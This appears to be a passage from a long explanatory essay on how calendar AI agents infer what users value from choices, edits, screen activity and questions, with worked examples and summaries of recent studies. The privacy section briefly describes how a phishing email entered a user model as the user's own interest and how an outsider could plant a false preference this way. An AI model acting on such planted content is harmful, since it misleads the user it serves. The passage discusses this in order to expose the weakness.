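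Skalse and Abate also proved that very different utility functions can produce nearly identical behaviour. With β = 1, a user with w = 0.26 would choose the spaced morning 50.75% of the time, and one with w = 0.24 would choose it 49.25% of the time. These users prefer opposite mornings, but an agent would need thousands of choices to tell them apart, and a small unnoticed influence on those choices could reverse its conclusion. The mistake would hardly matter in this case, because either user would lose less than two minutes' worth of unbroken time.

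These are worst-case results, and a simple formula can avoid some of them. The formula for U can't represent a large gain followed by a loss that cancels it, so an agent using U won't infer one. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible utility functions may help, but only if the true one isn't excluded. A formula without a term for gaps would exclude it for a user who values breathing room. Typical errors may also be smaller than the worst ones. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues, in experiments published in 2021, found that a wrong choice model could cause large errors in the inferred goal, but that the errors shrank as the model improved.

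### Users who are still learning

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that people already know what is good for them. But someone who has just started a job full of video calls may try packed mornings for a few weeks, then spaced ones, before finding out which they prefer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how well each one turned out. The paper considers two kinds of learner.

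A user is a no-regret learner if their average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An agent can serve such a user well by copying their latest choice. In the simplest setting, where the same options are always available and each has a value between 0 and 1, the agent's total loss is at most 1 more than the user's.

But the agent can't work out how much the user values each option. Suppose the user chooses the spaced morning every day from the start. That fits a user who gets nothing from a packed morning, and also one who finds the two equally good. Whatever the agent guesses, its total error in one of these cases will grow in proportion to the number of days. It can safely keep scheduling spaced mornings of the same kind, but it can't tell whether the user would still want the gaps if they meant losing twice as much unbroken time.

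The other kind of learner follows the Boltzmann rule at every stage, using estimates of each option's value that gradually approach the truth. The agent can learn how much the user values each option by counting choices and applying the Boltzmann rule in reverse. Suppose β = 1 and a user who understands their own preference would choose the spaced morning 80% of the time. The difference in utility is then ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so w = 0.71. If the user chose at random for the first 20 mornings and at the 80% rate afterwards, the agent would count, on average, 74 spaced mornings in the first 100 and estimate w at 0.60. After 1,000 mornings, the early choices would matter much less, and the estimate would be 0.70.

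Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error falls towards zero in this way, with high probability, if the user learns quickly enough. The agent has to know β. The guarantee applies only once the user has tried every option, and it is weaker when the user rarely picks some of them. It is still a conjecture that the agent can match the probabilities of the user's choices at a similar rate. A thousand working mornings is about four years, so an agent might do better to give recent mornings more weight than to wait for the early ones to average out. The researchers also point out that the Boltzmann rule does not realistically describe people's limited ability to reason, since it requires precise estimates of every option's value.

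### What an agent has to take as known

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust set out the assumptions that make a person's preferences identifiable, meaning that only one utility function fits the behaviour. Even under the Boltzmann rule, choices reveal only the differences in value between options. To recover a utility function from these differences, researchers usually assume that they know the discount rate and that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions. They also need either a formula for utility with few unknown weights or, in every situation, one option whose immediate value they already know.

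A wrong value for that known option can reverse the conclusion without making the predictions worse. Suppose β = 1 and a user accepts 80% of a superior's back-to-back invitations. Accepting must then be worth 1.39 units more than declining. If the agent takes declining to be worth 0, it concludes that the user values these meetings at 1.39. But if declining is actually worth −2, because the user worries about the superior's reaction, then the meetings are worth −0.61 and the user would rather not have received the invitations.

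The assumption about beliefs also fails for some users, such as those who overestimate their future spare time. An agent that predicts a user's choices correctly for the wrong reason may make mistakes when circumstances change. Suppose a user values a gap only because it makes the next call go better, which is worth 0.4 hours of unbroken time. If the agent records 0.4 hours as the value of the gap itself, it will predict the user's choices correctly as long as every call takes place. If clients cancel half the calls at the last minute, each gap will be worth only 0.2 hours on average. That is less than the quarter-hour it takes up, so the user would prefer the packed morning, but the agent would still schedule the spaced one.

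IRL can still work well on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned people's route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%. Drivers can usually take whichever route they like, and the roads are much the same on the next trip. A calendar agent has far less data, and many of the choices it learns from depended on what other people wanted.

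## What do corrections and closer observation add?

Suppose the agent schedules the four half-hour meetings back to back, and the user moves the last one from 10:30 to 10:45. The agent can compare the time it offered with the time the user chose instead. When the user accepts an invitation, however, the agent has to guess what alternatives the user had, and if a superior sent the invitation, there may have been none.

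The move makes sense only if w, the value of one gap measured in hours of unbroken time, is above 0.25. The move also took some effort, perhaps writing to everyone on the call. If that effort was as bad as losing 0.2 hours, w must be above 0.45.

The agent still doesn't know why the user moved the meeting. The user may have wanted a rest, needed time to prepare or done a colleague a favour. Further corrections can rule out some reasons. If the user always delays the fourth call in a row, whether it falls in the morning or the afternoon, a dislike of 10:30 can't be the explanation.

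### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that an agent can interpret corrections, past decisions, instructions and other behaviour with a single formula. It treats all of them as choices, but from different sets of options:

P(c) = exp(βU(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(βU(ψ(c′)))

This is the Boltzmann rule with one addition, the function ψ, which converts each option c into the schedule it stands for. The agent needs ψ because a typed sentence has utility only through the schedule it asks for. The table applies the scheme to a calendar.

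| What the user does | Options the agent assumes the user had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two mornings that the agent shows | The two mornings | That morning |
| Arranges the four meetings alone | Every possible arrangement | That arrangement |
| Moves the 10:30 meeting to 10:45 | Every change the user could have made | The agent's schedule with that change |
| Stops the agent halfway through booking | Stopping it or letting it finish | The meetings booked so far, or the full plan |
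| Types "leave me some room" | Every instruction the user might have typed | Any schedule that fits the instruction |
| Already has gaps in the calendar when the agent starts work | Every state the calendar could have been in | The past decisions that could have led to that state |

Considering what else the user could have said helps the agent interpret instructions sensibly. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Likewise, an agent could satisfy "leave me some room" by declining all four meetings, but a user who wanted that would probably have asked for it.

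An agent can use the kind of evidence in the last row of the table to learn from decisions it never saw. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably avoided walking on it on purpose. Similarly, an agent that finds 15 free minutes after nearly every call in the past three months can infer that someone probably kept those gaps on purpose.

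The formula doesn't specify which options to include, and a wrong list can reverse the agent's conclusion. When the user moves the 10:30 meeting to 10:45, the agent might assume the user considered only the original schedule and the new one. Or it might assume the user considered leaving zero, one, two or three gaps, and liked one gap best. The table shows what the agent would conclude from this single move if β = 3 and it initially considered three values of w equally likely.

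| Candidate w | Belief if the user compared two schedules | Belief if the user considered zero to three gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

With the longer list, when the user moves a meeting and creates one gap, the agent infers that the user doesn't care much about gaps, because someone who did would have made three. But making three gaps would have required moving three meetings, which the user may never have considered. Comparing two schedules is safer because the agent can be fairly sure that the user knew about both.

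An agent can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent of one another given the user's preferences. But they may share another cause, such as a migraine that leads the user to decline a call, move two meetings and ask for a quiet afternoon on the same day. An agent that counted these as four separate signs of a lasting preference would be far too confident. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that if the agent's model of the person is wrong, learning may leave it with a worse goal than one its designers could have written by hand.

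### Learning from edits

Language models can put the likely reason for a correction into words. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced PRELUDE, a framework for learning from the changes that people make to an assistant's drafts, and CIPHER, an algorithm that implements it. CIPHER doesn't retrain the language model. It stores a short description of what the user seemed to want in each past task, which the user can read and change. For each new task:

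1. CIPHER finds the most similar past tasks. If it retrieves more than one, a language model merges their descriptions into one.
2. The model writes a draft with that description in its instructions.
3. The user edits the draft. The cost is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the user's version.
4. If the cost is above a threshold, the model writes a new description to explain the edits. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

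Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising 200 documents and writing 200 emails. GPT-4 played the user, with a hidden preference for each type of source, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles. CIPHER wasn't given the type of source and had to identify which past tasks were similar. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, the best version of CIPHER reduced the total amount of editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. An agent given the hidden preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%.

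CIPHER could reduce editing without usually identifying the right preference. In the version that needed the least editing for emails, the description was closest to the correct preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The other three versions identified the preference more often but needed more editing. A calendar agent could also save its user work based on a wrong inference, such as that the user dislikes 10:30.

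Gao and colleagues found that the most common failure on summaries was misreading the reason for an edit, for example by missing that the user wanted a shorter text. They also found that agents that learned a single preference for every type of document wrote summaries that needed more editing than those of the agent that learned nothing. A calendar agent that added gaps everywhere after one correction might similarly create more work for a user who wants them only after a long run of calls.

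Measuring an edit by the number of tokens changed suits prose better than calendars. Changing 10:30 to 10:45 replaces only a token or two, which might be below the threshold, while rewriting a meeting's description replaces many more and gives the agent no information about breathing room. A calendar agent would need a measure based on what the user changed rather than how much.

*DoubleAgents* applies learning from edits to scheduling. Its agent emails seminar speakers, collects their available dates and assigns them to slots. When the user edits a plan, a language model summarises the change and the stage at which it happened, with the instruction "Do not infer motives". For the four meetings, it might record that the user moved the fourth call to 10:45 when three calls came directly before it. CIPHER would try to explain the change immediately. A description that gives no reason can't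 give a wrong one, but the agent still has to work out what to do on a different day. Because people want gaps for many reasons, an agent might do best to store the description with several possible explanations.

When users edit emails, *DoubleAgents* learns only from changes to format and style and ignores changes to content such as dates. This is reasonable for emails, but an agent that applied the same filter to calendar entries would discard most evidence about gaps between events.

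Ten people used the system on two consecutive days to schedule four simulated speakers. Their average rating of how well it matched their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12 out of 7, and their rating of the effort required fell from 3.20 to 1.88, a drop just short of statistical significance. No comparison group used a version that didn't learn, and participants had a day's practice by the second session, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the system's learning. Two organisers also used the system for three real events over periods of 4 to 12 days, with the right to approve every action. They reported that it fitted their work well, but they had to keep adjusting its rules as unexpected situations arose.

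### When the user changes nothing

An agent that learns from edits also has to decide what a lack of edits means. Suppose it schedules a packed week every Monday, and the user never changes the schedule. The agent assumes that a user who likes packed weeks leaves one unedited with probability 0.9, and a user who doesn't like them does so with probability 0.6. Each unedited week then multiplies the odds that the user likes packed weeks by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. After five weeks, even odds become 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, so the agent's confidence rises from 50% to 88%.

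But users may leave a schedule unedited because they haven't looked at it, or because moving meetings is more trouble than sitting through them. If this inertia means that a user who dislikes packing also leaves each week unedited with probability 0.9, the five weeks are no evidence either way and the agent should stay at 50%. The table shows what happens if the agent is unsure whether such a user has this inertia.

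| Chance the agent gives to inertia | Confidence that the user likes packing after 5 weeks | After 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 82% | 91% |
| 50% | 64% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

If an agent starts out assuming a 50% chance that its user never edits the schedule, even when they dislike it, it can never become more than 67% confident that the user likes a packed schedule, however many weeks pass without an edit. A user who dislikes packing but never edits anything is just as likely to produce those weeks as a user who likes it.

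A week with an edit is more informative than a week without one. If the agent rules out inertia, an edited week is four times as likely from a user who dislikes packing as from one who doesn't (0.4 against 0.1), so it offsets the evidence from about three and a half unedited weeks. The effort of making a correction explains part of this difference. If moving a meeting is as bad as losing 0.2 hours, a user with w = 0.4 will leave the packed morning alone even though they would prefer the gap. Their choice shows only that w is below 0.45.

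When a draft gets few or no edits, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. This rule worked in an experiment where GPT-4 edited any draft it judged not to satisfy the hidden preference. With a real user, the rule could make a mistake look increasingly well supported. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that the user likes packed mornings and schedules another one, and the user is too busy to react. The agent then stores the same conclusion again and finds both copies the next time it looks for similar mornings. An agent could avoid this by recording which conclusions came from edits and which it had only carried forward.

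An unedited schedule is better evidence when the agent knows that the user looked at it. If the user shortens the 10:00 meeting and leaves the other three unchanged, they have at least seen the packed morning and taken the trouble to change something. If they haven't opened the calendar all week, the agent should learn nothing from the lack of edits. The agent could also ask, though that has its own drawbacks.

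### Watching more than the calendar

A calendar doesn't show which meetings tired the user, but what the user does on the computer might. They could message a colleague that they need five minutes before the next call, or regularly join late after three calls in a row.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents the General User Model (GUM), a system that draws conclusions from such activity. GUM takes screenshots when the user types or clicks, and an AI model describes what they show. A language model then writes statements about the user, called propositions. Each has a confidence level from 1 to 10, an explanation and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. The system compares new propositions with related older ones and revises them. In the researchers' example, it first infers with confidence 6 that a user looks at ice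 cream recipes while writing. After the user also sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it infers with confidence 10 that ice cream recipes regularly distract this user.

A GUM could help with the problem of the missing feature. An agent whose formula had no term for gaps might find the proposition that the user gets tired during long runs of calls, and add that term without waiting for the user to correct a schedule.

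Shaikh and colleagues first tested the system on email. Eighteen people each supplied 200 recent messages and judged ten propositions from the full system. They rated 76% as accurate, including all those with the highest confidence. Five other people then let the system watch their screens for five days and rated 79% of a sample of its propositions as accurate. Some of these were close to statements of value. For example, the system inferred that one participant put their advisor's messages ahead of other people's, and that another was unhappy with their job.

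The confidence levels were less useful. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.17 for email and 0.28 for screens (lower is better). Giving every proposition a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, better than the system's score for screens. Most of the error came from confidence levels that were too low. This is safer than overconfidence, but an agent shouldn't treat these numbers as probabilities when it updates its estimate of w.

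Even a correct proposition may not settle how to schedule the morning. A user can find four calls in a row tiring and still prefer to finish by 11:00. From "Finds long runs of calls tiring", the agent can infer that w is probably positive, but not whether it is above 0.25. To learn that, it needs to see choices in which the user either gave up free time for a gap or declined to. The agent also can't learn much about rest from screens, because 15 minutes without typing could be a walk, a phone call or a conversation at the door.

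### Learning when to offer help

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Coco, a desktop assistant that builds on GUMs and also learns from the user's reactions. Its Observer Agent watches the screen, keeps a memory of the user's activities and repeatedly decides whether to offer help. If it decides to offer help, a separate Execution Agent prepares that help.

Coco counts an accepted offer as a success and a rejected one as a mistake. If it learned only from these reactions, it could avoid mistakes by never offering anything, so it also searches its records for moments when it stayed silent and the user later got stuck, repeated the same operation many times or turned to an AI tool. The search instructions include the rule "Never infer a preference merely from silence". Coco then uses the corrected decisions to rewrite the Observer Agent's instructions or fine-tune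 its model.

Ten people used Coco for a week in their everyday work. Shao and colleagues measured its timing with an F1 score, which balances unwanted offers against missed opportunities:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of offers the user rated as helpful, b the number they rejected, and c the number of times they asked for help when Coco had stayed silent. With five helpful offers, five rejected ones and four requests, F1 is 10/19, or 0.53. The average F1 across participants (the macro F1) rose from 0.199 to 0.515 during the week. On the first day, six of the ten participants had a score of zero because Coco made no helpful offers to them, but all six received some helpful offers after it adapted.

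A rise of this size is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and a change in the users' behaviour could also have raised the score. If the user in the example stopped asking for help, F1 would rise to 10/15, or 0.67, even if Coco had not improved. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted missed opportunities, since people can want help without asking for it.

They also tested Coco on recorded computer tasks with four simulated users. With the smallest model, adapting to feedback raised the average F1 from 0.19 to 0.48. Giving the model an exact description of each user raised it only to 0.39, so even an accurate user profile may not be enough for an agent to judge when to act. But the rate of unneeded offers also rose, from 5% to 25%, and the score didn't improve for the simulated user who wanted help only when stuck.

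Coco learned when to offer help, but it didn't learn what kind of schedule a person values. One of the researchers used Coco for a week and examined how its instructions changed. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" in a document often meant help would be welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were reading through the whole document.

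Suppose Coco offers to space out tomorrow's four meetings while the user is rushing to finish a report, and the user dismisses the offer. Coco can reasonably conclude that it asked at a bad moment, but it would be a mistake to take the dismissal as a preference for packed mornings, because the user may not have thought about the morning at all.

### What observation exposes

Calendar edits reveal when a user meets people and which meetings they change, while screenshots can reveal almost anything the user does on a computer. Before a GUM makes propositions, a filter is designed to block information the user wouldn't expect the GUM to record, based on what they have shared with others in the past. In the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, participants still flagged 7 of 180 propositions as violating their privacy. At that rate, a profile with 1,000 propositions would contain about 39 violations.

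One participant was surprised that some propositions named their friends. Another flagged three propositions, at least one of which came from a phishing email that the system had taken as a sign of the participant's own interests. An outsider could exploit this weakness. For example, a salesperson hoping for a slot might write that the user loves back-to-back calls. In the screen study, the filter let through sensitive topics because the participant had already discussed them with other people. This participant said the system should follow stricter rules than those people apply among themselves.

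Even willing users may not stay aware of what they are sharing. Two of the five people in the screen study sometimes forgot that the system was running. Another said they would never have installed it if they hadn't known and trusted the researcher.

The user's colleagues and friends usually haven't agreed to be observed. Their messages and faces appear on the user's screen, and a record of them can be useful to the agent. Coco's instructions are to keep people's names because names make later searches more accurate. An agent learning about breathing room might record that the user needs a rest after calls with Ana. This note is also about Ana, who can't see or correct it.

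One safeguard is to process the data on the user's device. Coco's Observer Agent can run on a single consumer graphics card, so the raw screenshots can stay on the user's machine. In the week-long study, the researchers received only counts of helpful offers, rejected offers and requests. However, the Execution Agent currently uses larger models in the cloud, and the context it retrieves from Coco's memory may go there too. Shaikh and colleagues also want people to run GUMs on their own devices, but in their studies the models ran on the research team's servers.

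Local processing means fewer companies receive the data, but the agent can still draw an unwelcome conclusion or keep it for years. Local processing also offers little protection if an employer controls the computer. Shao and colleagues warn that such a system could become a tool for surveillance. They recommend asking users for informed consent, and letting them withdraw it and inspect, correct or reset what the agent has learned. Several of Coco's users wanted to see more of this themselves.

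An agent can limit the exposure by collecting or keeping less data. If it already has a term for gaps, a few months of corrections may be enough to estimate w, and screenshots would add little. If it needs screenshots to discover that gaps matter, it could keep the conclusion and delete the images, but the user would then find it harder to check what the conclusion was based on.

Even if all the data stays on the device, the schedule can reveal private information. Colleagues who can see the user's calendar might notice that the agent leaves 15 minutes free after every call with Ana and after no others.

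## When should the agent ask, and what should it ask?

Before trying to infer what the user wants from months of decisions, a calendar agent could offer a setting that keeps time free around meetings. Calendar products already have such settings. Reclaim's *AI agents for Buffer Time & meeting breaks*, a page about an AI calendar app, lists time before and after meetings, travel time for events with a known location, adjustable lengths and flexible rules.

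This setting works well for users who already know they want 15 minutes after every call. Once they switch it on, the agent doesn't need a choice model or a theory about which invitations they could have refused. They can also see the rule and turn it off.

The setting is less useful to people who wouldn't think to look for it, such as the MeetMate participant who "subconsciously" avoided filling their calendar. If it's off by default, the agent can't conclude much from finding it off, because the user may dislike gaps or may never have opened the menu.

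A fixed rule also works badly when the break a user wants depends on the meeting. With a rule of 15 minutes after every meeting, the MeetMate participant who could skip the break after a two-hour run would lose 45 minutes of the afternoon to gaps they didn't need. More detailed rules could include the exception, but the user would have to think of it in advance.

The agent also can't tell from an "on" switch how much the user would give up for a gap. If a client can meet only in the quarter-hour the rule protects, the agent has to guess or ask.

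### Direct questions, choices and open questions

For the four half-hour meetings, the agent could ask directly about breaks, show the user two versions of the morning, or ask an open question about meetings in general. Each would give it different information about w, the value of one gap.

| Question | What the answer can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Would you like breaks between meetings? | Whether w is above zero | Whether w is above 0.25, because the question doesn't mention the lost free time |
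| Would you rather finish at 11:00 without breaks or at 11:45 with three? | Whether w is above 0.25 | The reason, and so what to do on a different day |
| What makes a day of meetings go badly for you? | A concern that the agent's formula has no term for | How much free time the user would give up for it |

A choice between two mornings suits people who would recognise their preference but not state it. It also shows that gaps mean finishing later, so a user who likes breaks in principle can still choose to finish early. But if the agent shows only these two mornings, it won't learn that the user would prefer a single break after the second call. An open question might reveal that.

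Open questions take more effort to answer than questions with two choices. *ProCompNav* (2026) describes a small study of questions that help a system find the particular object a person wants. The median answer took 2.69 seconds with two choices and 9.25 seconds when the question was open, and all 20 participants preferred two choices. Of the open answers in Korean, 89% had at most three words. An answer that short may be enough to pick out an object, but it is probably not enough to explain when someone needs a rest.

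In a second comparison, 14 of the 20 participants preferred to answer questions in one batch rather than at intervals during the task. A calendar agent could therefore put all its questions into a setup form. But the user would then be answering before having a real crowded morning to look at.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model questions a person and uses the answers to predict that person's judgements. The study compared question formats with 388 people on three tasks: predicting which articles someone would like, when they thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they considered valid. Each participant had up to five minutes with one method. GPT-4 asked some of them open questions, asked others yes-or-no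 questions, and gave others made-up examples to judge. Another group wrote a description of what they wanted without being asked any questions.

For articles and email addresses, open questions led to better predictions than written descriptions, and they did about as well for the moral judgements. People generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. They also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

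In the email task, only the made-up examples gave a statistically significant improvement over asking nothing. People find it hard to think of unusual addresses but easy to judge them when shown them, and the same may be true of crowded mornings. GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but people's responses to each format have probably changed less.

### What an answer is worth

Even a well-worded question interrupts the user. To decide whether to ask, the agent can estimate the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first.

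Suppose the agent is 70% confident that its user likes packed days and 30% confident that the user values slack. The table shows how much each type of user values a week's schedule, in arbitrary units.

| | Likes packed days (0.7) | Values slack (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed week | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Spaced week | 6 | 8 | 6.6 |

If the agent acts now, it should schedule a packed week, for an expected value of 7.6. If it first learned for certain whether the user values slack, it could schedule the right week in either case, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. Learning this is therefore worth 1.8 a week. All of that gain comes from the 30% chance that the user values slack, in which case the week's value rises from 2 to 8.

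Now suppose the question takes time and attention that the user values at 2 units. Asking isn't worthwhile for one week alone, but over four weeks the answer is worth 7.2 units.

Even a user with a settled preference may give a wrong answer, by misreading the question or replying in a hurry. Suppose answers are right 80% of the time. The chance that the user values slack and says so is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and switching to a spaced week then gains 6. The chance that the user likes packed days but says "I value slack" is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and switching then loses 4. The answer "I like packed days" changes nothing, because the agent was going to schedule a packed week anyway. On average, then, the answer is worth 0.24 × 6 − 0.14 × 4 = 0.88 a week.

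| How often answers are right | Value per week | After the cost of asking: 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 0.88 | −1.12 | −0.24 | 1.52 |
| 60% | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

An answer that is right 60% of the time has no value, however long the agent uses it. The agent would do best to schedule a packed week even after hearing that the user values slack, so it has no reason to ask. The answer starts to have value at about 61%.

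Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this calculation into a rule for agents built on language models:

net value of a question = (expected value of acting after the answer) − (value of acting now) − (cost of asking)

The agent calculates the net value of several possible questions and asks the one with the highest. It recalculates after each answer and acts once no question has a positive net value.

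A common alternative is to ask until the agent's confidence passes some threshold, but that doesn't account for the stakes. If every difference in the table of weeks were a tenth as large, the agent would be just as unsure about the user, but the answer would be worth only 0.18 a week. The answer can also be worth more when the agent is less unsure. It is worth 2 a week at even odds, but 2.4 when the agent is 60% confident that the user likes packed days, because the two schedules then have the same expected value and neither is a better default.

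Dong and colleagues tested their rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, online shopping and a choice of flights. The flight task most resembled scheduling. The agent saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds, could ask questions, and then had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across the four tasks and several penalties for asking, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand.

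The agent in these tests relied on a language model to estimate how likely each preference was and how the user would answer. If those estimates are overconfident, the agent will ask too little, and may fail to check a mistaken reading of the calendar. For example, the agent that ignored the superior's rank was 99.5% sure its user liked packed days. With the values above, it would value an answer at 6 × 0.005 = 0.03 a week, and would need to use that answer for more than a year to justify asking.

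### Counting future uses

Dong and colleagues' rule is based only on the decision at hand. In the example, a perfectly reliable answer is worth 1.8 a week, less than the 2 lost by asking. An agent that looked at one week at a time would therefore never ask, even if it went on to arrange the user's calendar for years.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, addressed this problem in October 2026 for agents that shop, book travel and schedule meetings for the same person over time. Their method, Active Preference Acquisition (APA), estimates the value of learning a missing preference m as:

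PPV(m) = E[Σ ΔUₖ(m)] − C(m)

PPV stands for prospective personalization value. ΔUₖ(m) is how much better the agent would do future task k if it knew m. The sum runs over all future tasks, and E averages over the tasks that might come up. C(m) is the one-time burden that asking places on the user, including effort and the risk of disclosing something personal.

In the researchers' example, asking a question carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each relevant task by 0.05. If the answer helps with only one task, asking results in a net loss of 0.10. The agent breaks even if the answer helps with three tasks and has a net gain of 0.05 if it helps with four.

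APA estimates the value of a question in four steps:

1. A language model picks up to ten unknown preferences from a fixed list, such as where the user likes to sit on a plane.
2. The model predicts how often each kind of task will come up.
3. The system tries out possible answers on sample tasks and measures how much each would improve its choice.
4. It subtracts the cost and asks the question with the highest net value per unit of effort. It then recalculates, and stops when no question is worth asking or it has used up its budget for that interaction.

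Wang and colleagues tested APA on 180 simulated users. Each user had 27 attributes, and the agent could see about half of them at the start. Most of the comparisons covered ten tasks, each with a value from 0 to 1. Net utility is the total value of the tasks minus penalties for effort and disclosure.

| Strategy | Average number of questions | Value of the tasks | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
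| Ask about everything unknown | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Ask what a language model ranks as most important | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Ask only if the current task justifies it | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| APA | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Best possible, with the answers and future tasks known | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

Asking about everything produced better results on the tasks than APA did, but it burdened users so much that they would have been better off with an agent that never asked. The same was true when a language model chose the questions it rated as important. APA's lead over asking only to help with the current task was small and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

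The difference was clearer for preferences that are worth learning only if they are used repeatedly. Over 20 tasks, these made up 34.4% of the valuable missing preferences that the agent could ask about within its limits. APA learned 80.3% of them, while the strategy based only on the current task learned 5.1%. Among the 120 users who had at least one such preference, APA's net utility was 0.263 higher, a statistically significant difference.

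The best possible strategy acquired only 44.9% of these preferences, because it could skip the ones whose actual benefit would not justify asking. The 80.3% is therefore not a score out of 100. APA still asks too much, since 39% of the attributes it asked about made no difference to any later task. Net utility barely changed (6.760) when the researchers replaced its predictions of each user's future with the assumption that every kind of task was equally likely. They suggest that the simulated tasks may have been too regular for predictions to help, or that the language model, which was fairly small, may have predicted badly.

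Under the best possible strategy, the agent never needed to ask about a reuse-only preference before the first task that used it. A calendar agent could likewise wait until the first crowded morning, when the user has a real day to look at, as long as it considers how the answer would help on later mornings when deciding whether to ask.

The simulated users always gave a clear answer or refused outright. Real users may be vague, change their minds or find the questions more annoying than the model predicts. The fixed list is a more basic limit for breathing room, because APA can't ask about a wish that isn't on it. The list includes the hours when a user likes meetings to start and the hours when they want none. If it had no entry for gaps, the agent would never ask about them, even if it expected to arrange the user's mornings for years.

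When wording a question about gaps, the agent should also consider what the user would have to disclose to answer it. A user who needs rest after calls because of an illness can choose between two possible morning schedules without mentioning the illness. But if the agent asks why they want the gaps, they have to reveal the illness, refuse to answer or invent another reason.

### Asking or being corrected

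The agent can also learn without asking, which the example so far has left out. A user who dislikes a packed week may change it, and the agent can learn from that correction what the user wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method called REVOIR that accounts for this possibility. REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game, in which the agent works for the user's goals without knowing at the start what they are.

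REVOIR uses a language model to list several things the user might want and to weight each by how well it fits the conversation. It then compares two values:

- **Asking:** the expected value of acting after the user's answer, minus the cost of reading the question and replying.
- **Acting:** the expected value of acting now, plus the expected value of acting again after any correction, minus the cost of making the correction.

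The agent asks only if the first value is higher. When the user can't correct the agent, the second value is just the value of acting now, as in the simpler rule.

In the scheduling example, assume the user loses 3 units by making a correction, slightly more than by answering a question. A user who likes packed days has nothing to correct, so the agent's loss comes only from the 30% chance that the user values slack. The table shows the agent's average loss over four weeks if it schedules packed weeks without asking, compared with knowing the user's type from the start.

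| What a user who values slack would do | Expected loss over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Correct the schedule before the first week starts | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 |
| Correct it after one bad week | 0.3 × (6 + 3) = 2.7 |
| Never correct it | 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 |

If the answer is reliable, asking carries a penalty of 2 in every case. Acting first is therefore better when the user will spot the problem and fix it in advance, but asking is better when the user would notice only after sitting through the week. If users who value slack either correct the schedule in advance or never do, acting first is better only when the chance that they correct it is above about 83%. An agent that counts on corrections could leave a user who never makes them with months of packed mornings.

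Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. When this simulated user could correct wrong answers, a version of REVOIR on a small Llama model asked fewer questions and also reduced the combined number of questions and corrections. Every other method they tried on that model increased the total.

In another test, ADAPT, the agent had to carry out cooking tasks in a simulated house for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and it couldn't rely on corrections. With examples of other users' preferences to draw on, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56% for new users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly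 the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked about one-eleventh as many questions.

The researchers also examined ordinary reasoning agents, which work through a problem in text before they reply. When these agents reasoned more, they generally asked fewer questions, and their answers didn't consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models spent the extra effort on improving their answer and not on considering whether to ask. They used small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the strongest current models may behave differently. But if a calendar fits both a user who likes packed days and one who can't refuse invitations, an agent can't work out which user it has by reasoning longer about the same calendar.

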